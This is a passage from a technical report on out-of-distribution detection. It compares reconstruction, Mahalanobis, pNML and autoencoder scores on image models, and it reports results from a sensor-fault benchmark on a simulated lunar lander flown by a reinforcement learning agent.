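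The predictor did much worse on other types of model. On ImageNet classifiers, its shortlists had an average regret of 1.05 thousandths, compared with 1.25 for random shortlists of the same size. On fine-tuned transformers, its shortlists averaged 3.0, worse than the 2.1 for random ones. Neural collapse may therefore help explain differences among similar CNNs without providing a general rule for choosing a score.

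The contrast between CNNs and transformers also has more than one possible cause, because the transformers have a different architecture from the VGG-13 networks and were pretrained on other photographs. Comparing pretrained CNNs with pretrained transformers on the same small datasets would help separate these causes.

### The reconstruction scores in the benchmark

All three reconstruction scores in this benchmark use the residual's unweighted length. The PCA version divides it by the embedding's length, as Guan and colleagues proposed. The kernel version follows Fang and colleagues, including their use of low-confidence training images as landmarks. The third score is ViM's residual without the logits. The benchmark includes no trained autoencoder and no residual weighted by its covariance, so it can't show whether MaRS would have done better than any of these three scores.

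The benchmark does include weighted scores for whole embeddings, such as the two Mahalanobis distances and pNML. pNML's formula includes hᵀ(HᵀH)⁻¹h, where h is the new embedding and the rows of H are the training embeddings scaled to unit length. Like a Mahalanobis distance, this term gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training embeddings have small components. Both pNML and the unweighted residual reached top groups on transformers for far out-of-distribution data. Since pNML also uses class probabilities, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

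### A test outside images

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) also compared autoencoders with distance-based detectors, this time on sensor readings. They tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander flown by a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learned to land by trial and error. The detectors worked on raw flight data, with no backbone or embedding. The lander's state at each time step is eight numbers, which give its position, speed, tilt and rotation and show whether each leg is touching the ground.

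Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine and delayed readings, with 20 flights for each. The autoencoder's score was the squared Euclidean length of its residual.

Timing could easily have distorted the results, because each fault began a third of the way through a flight and some scores rise during a flight even when nothing is wrong. Labelling the last two-thirds of normal flights as faulty gave an AUROC of 64% to 68% for the Mahalanobis distance and 46% for the autoencoder. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty reading with one from the same moment of a normal flight.

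The table shows the six best detectors. The last column is the share of normal readings flagged when the detector catches 95% of faulty ones. This is the reverse of how the rest of this report uses FPR95.

| Detector | Average AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next state from the last state and action | 87.4% | 37.8% |
| Statistics of recent readings | 83.9% | 38.4% |
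| Kernel density estimate | 73.0% | 60.9% |
| Disagreement between several models | 72.0% | 64.2% |
| Autoencoder, plain length | 70.5% | 66.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% |

The autoencoder beats the Mahalanobis distance by 5.6 points on average, but it isn't the best detector for any of the nine faults. The two leading detectors use information about how the flight develops over time. Even so, the best detector reaches an AUROC of only 69.7% on delayed readings.

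The Mahalanobis distance does well on some faults, with an AUROC of 98.1% when the readings suddenly shifted to a different range and 88.9% for a stuck engine. It also raised the alarm sooner than the autoencoder, after an average of 109 time steps compared with 130.

This comparison uses one simulated task and one trained agent, and it includes neither a confidence score nor a weighted residual. Its inputs are also only eight sensor readings, which give an autoencoder much less to compress than a 384-entry embedding would, so the autoencoder's lead over the Mahalanobis distance here is weak evidence about detectors that work on embeddings.
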